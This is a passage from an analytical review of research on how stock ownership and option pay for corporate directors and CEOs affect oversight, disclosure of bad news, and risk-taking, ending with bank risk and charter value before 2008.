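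Still, the correlation might not mean that owning stock makes directors oversee better. An investor might buy a large holding and join the board in order to remove the chief executive. Such investors would add to the correlation, but giving ordinary directors the same amount of stock might not make them act the same way. Wealthy directors can also buy more stock and need a board seat less, so their independence might come from their wealth rather than their stake. And the two studies share a co-author, Sanjai Bhagat, so they are not fully independent evidence.

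Executives' own stock may have the opposite effect on dismissals. Denis, Denis and Sarin (1997), in *Ownership structure and top executive turnover*, found that top executives were less likely to leave when officers and directors together owned a larger percentage of the company. This is compatible with the results for outside directors. A chief executive with 20% of the votes is hard to dismiss, while an outside director with $2 million of stock has a reason to dismiss him and too few votes to block a dismissal. Most studies of company value add the two kinds of holding together, which may hide both effects.

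Chen (2002), in *Additional Evidence on the Association Between Director Stock Ownership and Incentive Compensation*, found that executives received less incentive pay where outside directors owned more stock. Chen interpreted this as a sign of better oversight, on the view that part of the incentive pay was excess that a weak board had failed to prevent. It could also be that boards that watch managers closely have less need to motivate them with incentives. Both explanations suggest that directors who own more stock oversee better, but the second doesn't imply that anyone was overpaid.

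### Required and voluntary holdings

Companies increasingly require their directors to own stock. Bhagat and Tookes (2011), in *Voluntary and mandatory skin in the game*, read the annual shareholder documents of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and found that 35% had ownership requirements for directors in 2003 and 62% had them in 2005. A typical rule required directors to hold stock worth three times their annual retainer (a director's basic fee) or 5,000 shares, often with several years to comply. Aetna, for example, required $400,000 of stock within five years of appointment. Larger companies and those with more takeover defences were more likely to have a rule, as one would expect if boards use stock ownership to make up for weak discipline from elsewhere.

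Bhagat and Tookes then found that directors' holdings predicted the company's return on assets a year later. When holdings were one standard deviation higher, the return was about 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of around 14%. The amount that the company required its directors to hold did not predict the return.

"Voluntary" ownership here includes more than the shares directors chose to buy, because Bhagat and Tookes did not observe which shares those were. They included actual holdings and the required amount in the same estimate. The result for actual holdings therefore compares companies with the same requirement whose directors own different amounts. Some of the difference reflects purchases, but some will be stock that directors received as pay and kept, or shares they have owned since the company was small.

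Bhagat and Tookes interpret the results using Demsetz's argument. If each company sets its requirement at the best level for that company, differences in requirements should not predict performance. Holdings that depart from the requirement can still predict performance, and they do. On this reading, the requirements work, and directors who own more than required oversee better.

Another explanation is that people who choose to hold stock differ from those who don't. A director may keep her shares because she has seen the order book and expects a good year. Or she may care more about the company and would have worked just as hard without the stock. In either case, forcing a less informed or less committed director to buy the same number of shares would not reproduce the result.

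I find the first reading hard to accept because it assumes that companies choose the right requirement, which is what most needs testing. We would also see no correlation if requirements had no effect. They may have had little effect because most directors already owned far more stock than the rules demanded. In the median company, directors held about 25 times their annual retainer, while the average requirement in 2005 was about four times. Requirements did not predict actual holdings in 2003 and predicted them only weakly in 2005. So we can't learn much from these rules about what happens when a company makes directors buy stock.

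The result for actual holdings has a problem too, because a company's success raises the value of its directors' shares. Suppose that two directors at different companies each own 10,000 shares at $50. One company has an excellent year and its share price doubles, so its director now holds $1 million while the other still holds $500,000. Profitable companies tend to stay profitable for a while, so the larger holding will predict higher profits next year even if neither director has done anything. The estimates allow for industry, company size, debt, research spending and several features of governance, but not for current profitability, so this could account for some of the correlation, though I don't know how much.

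### Ownership targets, option plans and the pooled evidence

A more direct test is to follow companies that require people who own little stock to own more. Core and Larcker (2002), in *Performance consequences of mandatory increases in executive stock ownership*, studied companies that adopted minimum ownership targets for their executives. Before adoption, the executives had owned relatively little stock and the share price had done badly. Executives' ownership rose over the next two years, and both accounting and stock returns improved.

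This result is more encouraging for ownership requirements than the results for directors, but the two are consistent. A rule that made executives buy more stock could help if they had too little to begin with, while a rule that asked directors for a fraction of what they already owned would do nothing. But companies adopted targets after a period of poor performance, which often recovers anyway. A board worried enough to impose a target may also have changed the strategy or cut costs at the same time. The study also concerns executives, so it shows at most that they managed better, not that anyone oversaw them better.

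The closest counterpart for outside directors is *The Impact of Stock-Option Compensation for Outside Directors on Firm Value* by Fich and Shivdasani (2005), which found that large companies with stock option plans for outside directors had higher market values relative to book value and higher profitability. Share prices also rose when companies announced such plans. Permanent differences between companies less easily explain this rise, because it coincided with a specific change. However, the rise reflects investors' expectations rather than directors' later behavior. Investors might have expected closer oversight, or taken the plan as a sign that the board was optimistic. They might even have expected a bolder strategy, since options also reward volatility.

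Many studies have reached conflicting results. *Meta-analyses of Financial Performance and Equity* (Dalton and colleagues, 2003) pooled studies covering different kinds of owner and different measures of performance, and found little systematic relation between stock ownership and financial performance.

Their result is good evidence against the simple claim that companies do better when insiders own more. It is weaker evidence on whether owning stock changes how people oversee. Companies choose insiders' stakes to suit their circumstances, and pooling correlations doesn't correct for that. An average near zero may also hide real effects if value rises with ownership in some ranges or some companies and falls in others.

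I think it is more likely than not that a substantial dollar holding makes outside directors somewhat better at overseeing managers for shareholders. My main reason is the evidence on dismissals. The evidence on company value adds little, and there is almost none on how large the holding needs to be or whether required holdings work as well as voluntary ones. "Better" here is judged only by profit or market value. If a chief executive delays a product for a year of safety testing and profits fall, directors with more stock may be quicker to replace him, and the dismissal would count as good oversight by that standard.

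## Director stock pay and the disclosure of bad news

Directors with large shareholdings seem more willing to dismiss a failing chief executive, and their stake gives them a reason to prevent problems. But once there is a problem that investors don't know about, the same stake can give directors a reason to keep quiet, because disclosing it would lower the value of their own shares.

### When silence pays

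Suppose a director on the audit committee owns 10,000 shares that trade at $50. She learns that the company has booked sales it may never collect. If the committee makes management correct the accounts now, the share price will fall to $45. If it says nothing, the price will stay at $50 for a year and then drop to $35 when investors learn of the problem, because the losses will have grown and investors will no longer trust the company's figures.

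If the director can't sell her shares for two years, they will be worth $450,000 if the company discloses the bad news and $350,000 if it stays silent, so she should press for disclosure. If she can sell within the year, she can get $500,000 for them if the company stays silent, and the buyer bears the loss. US law forbids directors to trade on undisclosed bad news, but that stops her only if she knows the news, so a director who plans to sell has a reason to ask fewer questions.

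Even a director who can't sell may prefer silence if the problem might never surface. If the price has a probability *q* of staying at $50 permanently, silence is worth 50*q* + 35(1 − *q*) dollars per share on average, which exceeds $45 when *q* is above two-thirds. Options make silence even more attractive. An option to buy at $45 would have no exercise value after either prompt disclosure or late discovery, so its holder gains from waiting if there is any chance that the problem goes away.

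A director who is about to receive stock has the opposite bias. If the company will grant her $100,000 of shares next month, she gets 2,000 shares at a price of $50 and about 2,220 at $45, so she gains if an overly gloomy report this month lowers the price.

The length of time before stock vests does seem to matter for chief executives. Gu, Lu and Yu (2022), in *CEO Equity Incentive Duration and Expected Crash Risk*, used the prices of traded options on companies' shares to infer how much crash risk investors expected. They found that investors expected less crash risk where the chief executive's stock and options took longer to vest.

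### Experiments with students and directors

*Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?* (Magilke, Mayhew and Pike, 2009) tested both biases in experimental markets where students played audit committee members. One group received no stock-like pay, another received a bonus tied to current shareholders' wealth, and a third received a bonus tied to future shareholders' wealth. Current shareholders gain from a flattering report because they can sell at a higher price, while future shareholders gain from a gloomy one because they can buy more cheaply.

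The students paid in current stock preferred aggressive reports, which favoured current shareholders at the expense of future ones. Those paid in future stock preferred overly conservative reports, and those paid no stock were the most objective.

Because the researchers assigned the pay, endogeneity can't explain the result. But the students had no careers or reputations to lose, and no shareholder could sue them. The experiment also measured how they preferred to report, whereas the usual argument for stock is that it makes directors look harder for problems. The experiment is good evidence that stock can bias a report, but we can't reliably infer from it how large the bias is on a real board.

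At least in private, real directors were also more inclined to side with management when they imagined owning stock. Rose, Mazza and colleagues (2013), in *The Influence of Director Stock Ownership and Board Discussion Transparency*, gave 72 active directors a case about a fictional company whose management had booked $2.2 million of revenue on long-term contracts. The head of internal audit had compelling evidence that the figure should be $1.4 million. (Rose and colleagues put the difference at $1.2 million, apparently by mistake.) The outside auditor considered the difference too small to matter, so the directors were free to decide either way.

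Rose and colleagues randomly assigned directors to assume that they owned either stock worth at least four times their annual cash pay or no stock. They also varied whether shareholders and auditors would learn what the board had said. Each director then estimated how likely they were to require the correction. The table shows the average estimates, converted into the likelihood of siding with management.

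| Director's assumed holding | Discussion stays private | Discussion becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| No stock | 37% | 46% |
| At least four times annual cash pay | 63% | 34% |

In private, directors with stock were much more likely than those without it to side with management. Publicity removed this difference and may have reversed it, but the 12-point gap in the public condition is weak evidence because each group had only 17 or 18 directors. In follow-up questions, directors with stock saw more risk to their reputations when the discussion would be public. Directors without stock worried instead that a visible dispute would hurt the share price, even though they had no stake in it.

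Boards have no legal duty to publish their discussions, so the private condition is closer to normal practice. But the holdings were imaginary. Directors may underestimate how much real money would sway them, or they may behave better when a false report could lead to a real lawsuit.

Publicity may not always help, either. Rose, Rose and colleagues found in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?* that directors who were friends with the chief executive were more willing to cut research spending so that he would earn his bonus. They cut even more when the company disclosed the friendship. Disclosing a conflict of interest might make people feel free to act on it, whereas publishing the discussion lets shareholders judge the decision itself.

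Accounting Today's *Audit Committee Comp Influences Auditor Support* describes another experiment, in which a team led by Jim Bierstaker asked 56 audit committee members of public companies to consider a dispute between management and the outside auditor. The members assumed that their pay was all cash, 80% options that vested within the year, or mostly long-term options. Those who assumed mostly long-term options were more likely to support the auditor. This fits the example above, in which a director who can't sell soon has more to fear from late discovery. It is also compatible with the result for future stock in the student experiment, because those students gained from a low price now, while these directors would gain from a high price later.

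### Option pay and restatements

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson (2008), in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements*, compared 153 companies that had restated their accounts because of error or fraud with 153 that had not. They found that both short-term and long-term options for audit committee members were associated with more restatements. They had expected this for short-term options, but had expected fewer restatements where members received long-term ones.

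The result for long-term options conflicts with Bierstaker's experiment. One possible reason is that companies with more growth opportunities give their directors more options, as Bryan and colleagues found, and fast-growing companies may also make more accounting errors. Restatements are also an ambiguous measure of oversight. Archambeault and colleagues chose them because they are relatively objective and costly, but a company restates only if it made an error and someone found it. A careful committee prevents new errors and uncovers old ones, so more restatements could mean worse accounts or better detection.

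Other studies look more directly at the committee's decisions. *Audit Committee Equity Incentives and Stock Price Crash Risk*, by Shen, Li and colleagues, cites a finding by Campbell and colleagues (2015) that companies whose audit committees held more options were more likely to meet or beat analysts' earnings forecasts. This could reflect manipulated accounts or simply good results. The paper also cites Keune and Johnstone (2015), who looked at errors that managers had been allowed to leave uncorrected. Short-term and long-term options were associated with tolerance of errors in opposite directions. This pattern is harder to explain by better detection, and it resembles the students' opposite biases.

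Stock pay is less strongly linked to alleged fraud for independent directors than for executives on the board. Jain, Adegbite and Nguyen, in *‘No’ to stock-based compensation for directors*, compared 354 companies that faced shareholder lawsuits over misleading accounts or other disclosures between 2005 and 2019 with 354 similar companies. The sued companies paid their directors 50% of their compensation in stock and options, compared with 46% at the other companies. After adjustment for other differences, the relation was significant only at the 10% level, and it came from executive directors. Neither independent directors' stock pay nor the percentage of the company they owned was significantly related to alleged fraud.

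### Stock pay and share-price crashes

The evidence on crash risk is more favourable to stock pay. If stock prices crash because managers held back bad news, better oversight should prevent some crashes by bringing the news out sooner and in smaller pieces.

Qian, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Skin in the game*, examined US companies from 2008 to 2021, with 5,026 observations of one company in one year. They measured equity pay as the share of outside directors' total pay that came in stock and options. They used two common measures of crash risk, both of which start from a company's weekly share returns after removing movements of the whole market:

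- Negative skewness (NCSKEW) is high when the worst weeks are far more extreme than the best ones. A share that rises slightly in 51 weeks and loses a quarter of its value in the other scores high.
- Down-to-up volatility (DUVOL) compares how widely returns vary in below-average weeks and in above-average weeks. It is higher when the bad weeks vary more.

Tan and his co-authors found that crash risk was 26–28% lower when equity pay was one standard deviation higher. They controlled for company size, profitability, debt, volatility and several features of the board, and found no level of equity pay at which the relation reversed.

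These percentages probably make the effect sound larger than it is. Shen and colleagues, who studied audit committees between 2001 and 2018, report a similar reduction in NCSKEW of about 14%, a fall of 0.020 from an average of 0.149. But the standard deviation of NCSKEW across their sample is 0.777, so the fall is less than 3% of the normal variation between observations. Skewness can be positive or negative and its average is close to zero, so even a small change is a large percentage of the average. If Qian and colleagues also calculated their percentages from the average, the same caution applies.

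Qian and colleagues also examined how equity pay might reduce crashes. Companies with more equity pay had less excess investment and fewer restatements due to fraud. Their share prices fell less when they announced bad earnings, which Tan interprets as a sign that some of the news had already come out. The smaller falls could also mean that the accounts made bad results look milder.

To test whether paying directors in stock reduces crash risk, the study used a 2012 Delaware court ruling, *Seinfeld v. Slager*, which exposed directors' pay to closer legal scrutiny. Companies incorporated in Delaware then raised the equity share of directors' pay, and their crash risk fell more than that of companies incorporated elsewhere. This natural experiment is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it isolates the effect of stock only if the ruling affected crash risk in no other way. The added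 scrutiny might also have made directors more careful in general.

Shen and colleagues instead compared companies that raised the equity incentives of their audit committees by at least 30% with similar companies that did not. The two groups had similar crash risk beforehand. Afterwards, NCSKEW fell by 0.196 more at the companies that raised equity incentives, mostly in the second and third years. This is almost three times the difference that their main estimate implies between a committee paid entirely in cash and one paid entirely in stock, so these companies probably made other changes too, such as bringing in new management or reforming the board more widely.

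Shen and colleagues also report comparing each company with itself over time, but the estimates and t-statistics are identical to those from their main comparison between companies. Two different tests are very unlikely to produce identical results, so it is safer to give this one no weight until someone repeats it.

Both groups of researchers found stronger effects where other monitoring was weak. Qian and colleagues found a stronger relation at companies that were hard for outsiders to assess, had entrenched managers or had investors who traded in and out quickly. The relation was also stronger where directors were less busy. Shen and colleagues found it mainly at companies with little debt and few large institutional shareholders, and where the committee had more financial expertise. We would expect this pattern if stock makes capable directors pay more attention and their attention matters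 most where few others are watching.

Neither study measured when directors could sell their shares, which largely determines whether they profit from withholding bad news. The equity share of pay is also not a good measure of a director's whole stake. A director who receives $150,000 of stock this year may already own $3 million of it, or may sell old shares as new ones arrive. Fang, Tang and Veeren (2024) raise the possibility of such sales by executives and directors who receive options.

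The results for directors don't apply to executives. Amadeus (2015), in *Essays on the Corporate Implications of Compensation Incentives*, found that companies whose executives gained most from volatility had a 21% higher risk of a crash than those whose executives gained least. Executives choose the company's risks and can hide bad results, so options may encourage them to take more risk and hide more bad results. The evidence on crashes gives some support for paying outside directors in stock, but not for paying executives that way.

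### Accounting errors and other bad news

Accounting errors are convenient to study because an outside auditor checks the accounts every year and mistakes often come to light. A director who can't sell her shares for several years therefore has good reason to want errors corrected early. Other bad news may stay hidden for much longer. If a factory has contaminated the local groundwater, the neighbours may never trace it to the company. The director in the first example would prefer silence if she thought the chance that they never would was above two-thirds, even if she could never sell a share. Directors of an AI company could have the same incentive to stay silent about an incident that harms outsiders.

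Studies of crash risk have a similar limitation, because a company that successfully conceals the contamination has no stock price crash and would look well governed.

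## Stakes and risk-taking outside banking

A company can disclose bad news promptly and still take large risks. Theory does not settle whether a stake in the company makes the people in charge take more risks, since options can lead an executive to take more risk or less. Most of the evidence concerns chief executives (CEOs), whose options are usually worth far more than any director's.

### Chief executives' options and company policy

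Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006), in *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*, found that among CEOs with the same delta, those with a higher vega ran companies that spent more on research and less on plant and equipment, had fewer lines of business and borrowed more. Coles and colleagues count all four as riskier choices. Riskier policies also led companies to give their CEOs more vega and less delta, so part of the raw correlation between vega and risk comes from boards fitting pay to the business.

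Coles and colleagues tried to separate the two directions of causation statistically, which requires assumptions about what affects pay and what affects policy. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, object that the method assumes the riskiness of a company's business has no effect on the projects it chooses. That assumption is hard to believe for a drug developer, for example. Later researchers therefore looked for outside events that changed either what CEOs were paid or the risks they faced.

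### When the threat of a takeover recedes

In the mid-1990s, court rulings in Delaware made it easier for the boards of companies incorporated there to resist hostile takeovers. A CEO who takes too little risk lowers the share price, which attracts buyers who would replace her. When a takeover is less likely, she can be more cautious with less danger of losing her job.

*Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation* (Low, 2009) found that managers of the protected companies cut risk by 6%, mostly at companies whose CEOs had a low vega. An earlier draft (Low, 2006) put the overall cut at 5% and the cut at low-vega companies at more than 10%.

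The rulings gave all the protected CEOs an opportunity to reduce their companies' risk but left existing options unchanged. CEOs whose options would have lost value from lower volatility mostly did not take that opportunity. This is better evidence than a simple correlation between vega and risk, but boards had chosen each CEO's vega, so companies with low-vega CEOs may have differed in other ways, such as having more mature businesses whose risk was easier to cut.

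### When a workplace chemical turns out to cause cancer

Gormley and colleagues used a different kind of surprise: the addition of a chemical to the US National Toxicology Program's list of known carcinogens. If a company's workers have already handled the chemical, the company faces a new risk of lawsuits and costly regulation. Gormley and Matsa had earlier estimated a typical liability at about 5% of the company's assets, enough to raise the median exposed company's probability of financial distress thirtyfold.

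The researchers compared 143 companies in exposed industries with 341 others, using additions to the list in five years between 1985 and 2004. In the three years after a listing, boards of exposed companies gave their CEOs annual grants with less vega and less delta, and those CEOs exercised over $1 million more of their options than other CEOs did. This confirms that a company's risks affect how it pays its CEO, the reverse causation that makes simple comparisons of pay and risk unreliable.

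But a CEO's accumulated holdings change much more slowly than her yearly pay. Options and shares that CEOs held before the listing still supplied almost half of their vega three years later. Gormley and colleagues could therefore measure each CEO's vega in the year before the listing, when nobody expected it, and see how she responded to the news.

The variance of the exposed companies' share returns (the square of their volatility) rose by about 0.10 on average, and by a further 0.05 where the CEO's vega was one standard deviation higher. At a company with the sample's average variance of 0.23, volatility would rise from about 48% to 57% with a CEO with average vega, and to 62% with the higher-vega CEO.

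The difference arose after the news, when CEOs with a higher vega built up less cash and cut research spending less. They were also 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy an unrelated business, a common way to spread risk. These differences held up well when Gormley and colleagues controlled for the company's finances and the CEO's age and tenure. The results for overall volatility and borrowing were weaker and significant only at the 10% level.

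CEOs with a higher delta, by contrast, cut debt more and saved more cash. This difference matters for the choice between shares and options, because ordinary shares add delta and almost no vega. A CEO with a large shareholding and few options had a strong reason to protect the company from the new risk, while options weakened that reason.

The experiment has two limits. It shows how CEOs respond to a risk that someone else has imposed, which may differ from how readily they seek risk out. Gormley and colleagues also measured only financial outcomes (cash, debt, research and acquisitions), not whether CEOs made the workplace safer.

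### An accounting rule that made options expensive

For years, US accounting rules let companies value a CEO's options at the amount by which the share price exceeded the strike price on the day of the grant. Nearly all companies set the strike at that day's share price, so they reported no cost. FAS 123R, a standard that took effect in December 2005, required them to report the options' fair value as an expense. This reduced reported profits but didn't change the incentives the options gave CEOs.

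*Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) found that options then fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of CEOs' pay. The companies that faced the largest accounting charges cut options most. The cuts were generally unrelated to how much a company stood to gain from encouraging risk, as judged by its research spending and growth opportunities.

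Companies replaced the options with bonuses, restricted stock and other long-term awards. Vega fell significantly, while delta changed only modestly. If vega makes CEOs take risks, companies should have become safer, but Hayes and colleagues found little sign of this in borrowing, investment or overall risk. They concluded that companies had generally not used options to encourage risk-taking, and that favourable accounting was an important reason for the popularity of options.

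### Option grants on a fixed schedule

Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, did find that options lead CEOs to take more risk. They used the fact that many boards set a CEO's options for two or more years at a time.

Under a fixed-value plan, a CEO receives options worth the same amount each year, then typically gets a large increase when the plan ends. Companies tend to use plans of equal length, so Shue and Townsend used the length of each plan to predict when the next would start. Using the predicted date rules out cases where a CEO negotiated an early increase because she was about to change the company's strategy. In years when a new plan was predicted to start, the value of new options rose about 15% more than in other years, and the share price became more volatile.

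This pattern might have arisen because companies start new pay plans and new strategies on the same schedule. But Shue and Townsend found no unusual number of product launches or expansions in those years, and no unusual amount of maturing debt. Among the predicted first years, volatility rose only in those when the CEO's option pay actually increased.

Their second test used fixed-number plans, under which the CEO receives the same number of options each year. A grant of 28,128 options might be worth $1 million when the share price is $100. If the price rises to $120 by the next year, the same number of new options is worth $1.2 million, while a CEO on a fixed-value plan still gets $1 million. When share prices rise across an industry, CEOs on fixed-number plans get an increase that CEOs on fixed-value plans don't, and neither group caused it. Volatility rose more at the companies whose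 CEOs got the increase.

The two tests rest on different assumptions but produced similar estimates. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised volatility by 2.8–4.2%, which would raise a typical share's volatility from 29% to about 30%. The estimates are imprecise. The first test's central estimate is 3.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%.

Nearly half of the increase came from extra borrowing. Shue and Townsend could not tell whether options changed how much companies invested, because those estimates were too noisy.

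### Why the two results differ

Shue and Townsend studied CEOs who received more options on top of their other pay, which raised both vega and delta. After FAS 123R, companies replaced options with other rewards, and delta hardly changed. In principle, this makes the accounting change a cleaner test of how vega affects risk-taking. It is therefore surprising that risk did not clearly fall, though several explanations are possible.

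The CEOs' reward for taking risks may have fallen less than the measured vega did. Shue and Townsend point out that much of the stock that replaced options was performance-vesting, so the CEO received it only if the company met a target. Like an option, such an award pays nothing below the target and progressively more above it. By 2008, nearly 40% of equity awards vested this way. The standard data do not allow researchers to calculate the vega of these awards, so a company that replaced options with them would appear to have removed the incentive to take risks, even though the new awards also provided one.

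CEOs also kept their old options, and the carcinogen study found that such holdings can dominate a CEO's incentives for years after a board changes her yearly grants. Shue and Townsend found that a new grant had three to five times as much effect on volatility when it was large relative to the options the CEO already held. If many CEOs had large holdings in 2005, somewhat smaller grants might have barely changed their behaviour.

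The rule's timing also makes its effects hard to measure. The standard-setter published a draft in March 2004, and Gormley and colleagues note that more than a hundred companies had started to expense options voluntarily as early as 2002. *Accelerated Vesting of Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123-R* examines companies that moved up the vesting dates of existing options before the rule took effect. The rule applied to every company at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and the financial crisis of 2008 soon made almost every share more volatile.

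A study of the same rule that used a comparison group also found a fall in risk. In *The causal effect of option pay on corporate risk management*, Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2016) compared oil and gas companies that had paid their CEOs in options before the rule with similar companies that had not, or that had already chosen to expense the options. After the rule, the first group hedged much more than the second.

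*CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* reports an 8% fall in total risk at the companies that the rule affected. It attributes the fall to option incentives that companies lost and did not replace with other incentives or better governance. This fits the idea that many companies in the Hayes study replaced the incentives they lost.

On this evidence, options probably lead CEOs to take somewhat more risk, at least when a board adds moderately to what they already hold. Shue and Townsend warn that very large grants could have the opposite effect. They also found that the effect was roughly twice as large in finance and high technology as in other industries, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

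### What kind of risk options encourage

Volatility measures gains and losses alike, so it can't show whether a CEO's risks tend to turn out well. Sanders and Hambrick (2007), in *Swinging for the fences*, separated three parts of risk-taking: how much a company spends on risky investments, how widely the outcomes vary, and how likely an extreme loss is. CEOs with more stock options made larger investments, and their companies had more extreme gains and losses, with big losses more common than big gains.

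An option holder has little reason to avoid such a pattern, because she loses no more on the option from a disastrous result than from a poor one. An executive with ordinary shares loses more from the disastrous result. However, the companies had chosen how to pay their CEOs, so the options may not have caused the extreme results.

Armstrong and Vashishtha (2012), in *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value*, instead separated systematic risk, which comes from a share moving with the whole market, from risk specific to the company, such as whether a new drug works. A CEO can hedge market risk in her own portfolio by trading a fund that tracks the market, but she can't easily hedge company-specific risk. If she wants more volatility to raise the value of her options, she therefore has reason to prefer market risk. Armstrong and Vashishtha found that a higher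 vega was associated with more systematic risk but not with more company-specific risk.

A board that grants options to encourage invention may therefore only make the company more sensitive to the business cycle. This fits poorly with the link Coles and colleagues found between vega and research spending, since research outcomes are mostly specific to the company. One possible explanation is that the extra research was too small a part of the company to affect its share price much.

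Vega is also incomplete. *Managerial Incentives to Increase Risk Provided by Debt, Stock, and Options* (2017) notes that it ignores the incentives from a manager's shares and inside debt. A measure that combines these with the incentives from options explained managers' risk choices better than vega alone.

### Outside directors

An outside director usually has less to lose from a failed risk than a CEO, who may lose her career and much of her wealth, while the director loses a part-time job. Stock pay might therefore push directors towards risk more strongly than it pushes executives.

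Bryan and Klein (2004), in *Non-Management Director Options, Board Characteristics, and Future Firm Investments and Performance*, studied option grants to outside directors at US companies between 1997 and 2002. Companies that made these grants gave each outside director options worth about $77,000 a year on average. Where options made up more of the directors' pay, research and capital spending grew more in the following year and the share price was more volatile. Bryan and Klein controlled for the CEO's own options and for features of the board. They also repeated the analysis with restricted stock and found that options were associated with more risk-taking than restricted stock was.

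Capital spending is an ambiguous sign of risk. Coles and colleagues treated lower spending as riskier, because factories are a safer investment than research. The increase in capital spending that Bryan and Klein found could mean that directors with options approve more investment of every kind. Growing companies also tend to pay directors in options and to invest more, and the statistical adjustments may not have fully accounted for this.

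The effects of directors' and CEOs' stock options on corporate risk-taking are not simply additive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Increase a Company's Risk Taking* describes research by Yuval Deutsch, Thomas Keil and Tomi Laamanen on companies in the S&P Composite 1500 between 1996 and 2002. On average, CEOs held options worth more than $3.5 million and outside directors held about $100,000 worth. Both were associated with more risk, which the researchers measured by volatility relative to the market and by research spending.

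Directors' options had a substantially stronger effect on risk-taking than CEOs' options. They raised risk most where the CEO had few options. As the CEO's options increased, this effect shrank and eventually reversed, so that more options for directors went with less risk. The researchers suggest that each company has a best level of risk, and that further incentives do little once the company reaches it. They also suggest that directors and a CEO who all want bold action may disagree about which action to take, and settle on a timid compromise.

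A third possible explanation is that directors with a stake have a reason to restrain a CEO with many options if she takes more risk than shareholders want. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it compares companies that chose both their CEOs' and their directors' options.

The size of a grant relative to earlier ones may also matter. People often gamble more readily with money they have just won, which is called the house money effect. Lim and McCann (2013), in *The influence of relative values of outside director stock options*, found that companies took more risk when outside directors received options worth more than their earlier grants. The relation was weaker where the CEO owned a lot of stock or also chaired the board. A CEO with a large shareholding has much to lose, and one who chairs the board may be able to resist directors who want more risk.

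Options may also affect directors and CEOs in opposite ways when a company is in trouble. Lim and McCann (2014), in *Performance Feedback and Firm Risk Taking*, studied research spending at US manufacturers from 1992 to 2006. They predicted that after poor results, large option grants would make a CEO more cautious, because her job and pay were already at risk, but would make outside directors more willing to support risky projects. After good results, both would become more cautious to protect what their options had gained. The data largely supported these predictions. This suggests that a board with many options is most likely to press for risk when the company has fallen behind, which is also when its CEO is least likely to want it.

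Boumosleh (2012), in *Firm investment decisions, dividend policy, and director stock options*, inferred directors' appetite for risk from dividend policy and reached a similar conclusion about their stock options. He also concluded that options bring directors' attitudes to risk closer to managers'. That may help a board and its CEO agree on a strategy, but it weakens the board as a check if that strategy is reckless.

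These results may be compatible with the finding by Qian and colleagues that companies that paid outside directors more in stock and options had fewer share-price crashes, because the periods, types of pay and outcomes differ. The studies of risk-taking mostly cover the years when options were popular, while the period Qian and colleagues studied began in 2008. Bryan and Klein report that companies such as General Electric had started to replace directors' options with stock units by 2003. A company can also make bolder investments and still be quicker to disclose the failures. Still, there is much less evidence on directors' shares than on their options, and none of these studies of directors had a natural experiment as good as the best ones for CEOs.

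### Was the extra risk bad for shareholders?

Several of these researchers start from the view that managers take too little risk, and their evidence gives it some support. Low found that the caution that followed the Delaware rulings destroyed value. In the carcinogen study, exposed companies used shareholders' money poorly when they bought unrelated businesses, judging by the fall in share prices when they announced the purchases. The companies in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* reduced risk by expanding into safer lines of business that investors valued less. Shareholders who already own shares in many companies gain little from such diversification.

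Bryan and Klein found that companies that gave outside directors a larger share of their pay in options tended to have higher profitability and a higher Tobin's Q the following year. They acknowledge that this pattern should not appear if every company already granted the best amount of options. Either companies granted too few, or the analysis missed something else that successful companies have in common.

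But shareholders don't necessarily benefit from every risk that options encourage. In Sanders and Hambrick's study, big losses outnumbered big gains. Shareholders who want more exposure to the market can buy it cheaply without paying a CEO to provide it. And when extra volatility comes from borrowing, the company hasn't found any better projects, and any gain to shareholders may be risk shifting, which comes at creditors' expense.

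Excessive caution probably costs shareholders a significant amount of money, and options are probably a crude remedy. They make CEOs bolder without ensuring that the additional risks are worth taking. Caution may also benefit people other than shareholders. When CEOs stockpiled cash after a workplace chemical turned out to cause cancer, shareholders may have preferred to receive the money, but the companies were better able to compensate workers who fell ill.

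## Ownership and risk at banks before 2008

Lenders to an ordinary company have a reason to watch what it does with their money, which limits how far its owners can gamble. A bank's main lenders are its depositors, and a government guarantee on deposits removes most of their reason to watch. If stock ownership encourages risk shifting anywhere, it should do so at banks.

### Borrowed money and insured lenders

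A bank borrows most of what it lends. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, followed 367 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1991 to 1995. Their capital, the part of the assets that belongs to the owners, averaged 7.9% of assets. Relative to their assets, they had less capital to absorb losses than the indebted company in the earlier example, which had 10%.

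Lenders in that example charged for the gamble if they foresaw it. Insured depositors don't need to, because the insurer repays them if the bank fails, so they will lend to a reckless bank as cheaply as to a careful one. If the insurer also charges every bank the same premium, as the US insurer did until the 1990s, a bank can take more risk without paying more for its deposits. Economists call this the moral hazard of deposit insurance.

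The insurer and the regulators then have to monitor the banks. Demsetz and colleagues cite Edward Kane's argument that both may do this badly. A regulator who expects to leave the job in a few years can let a failing bank stay open, so that the loss falls on a successor and eventually on taxpayers.

### Charter value

A bank's owners may still have a lot to lose if it fails, including its charter value (also called franchise value), which is the present value of the profits the bank can expect to earn if it stays in business. Some of this value comes from rules that keep competitors out. Some comes from knowing borrowers well, and a failed bank can't easily sell that knowledge.

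Suppose two banks each have $80 million of capital and can take a bet with even odds of adding $150 million to the bank's value or closing it. The first bank's charter is worth $5 million, so its owners will take the bet because they stand to lose $85 million, but the owners of the second, whose charter is worth $200 million, will refuse because they stand to lose $280 million.

Michael Keeley used this reasoning in 1990 to explain why US banks became riskier in the 1980s. For about 45 years after federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, other rules limited where banks could open and how much interest they could pay. These limits made charters valuable, and banks took little risk despite the insurance. Deregulation and competition from money market funds and finance companies then made charters less valuable.

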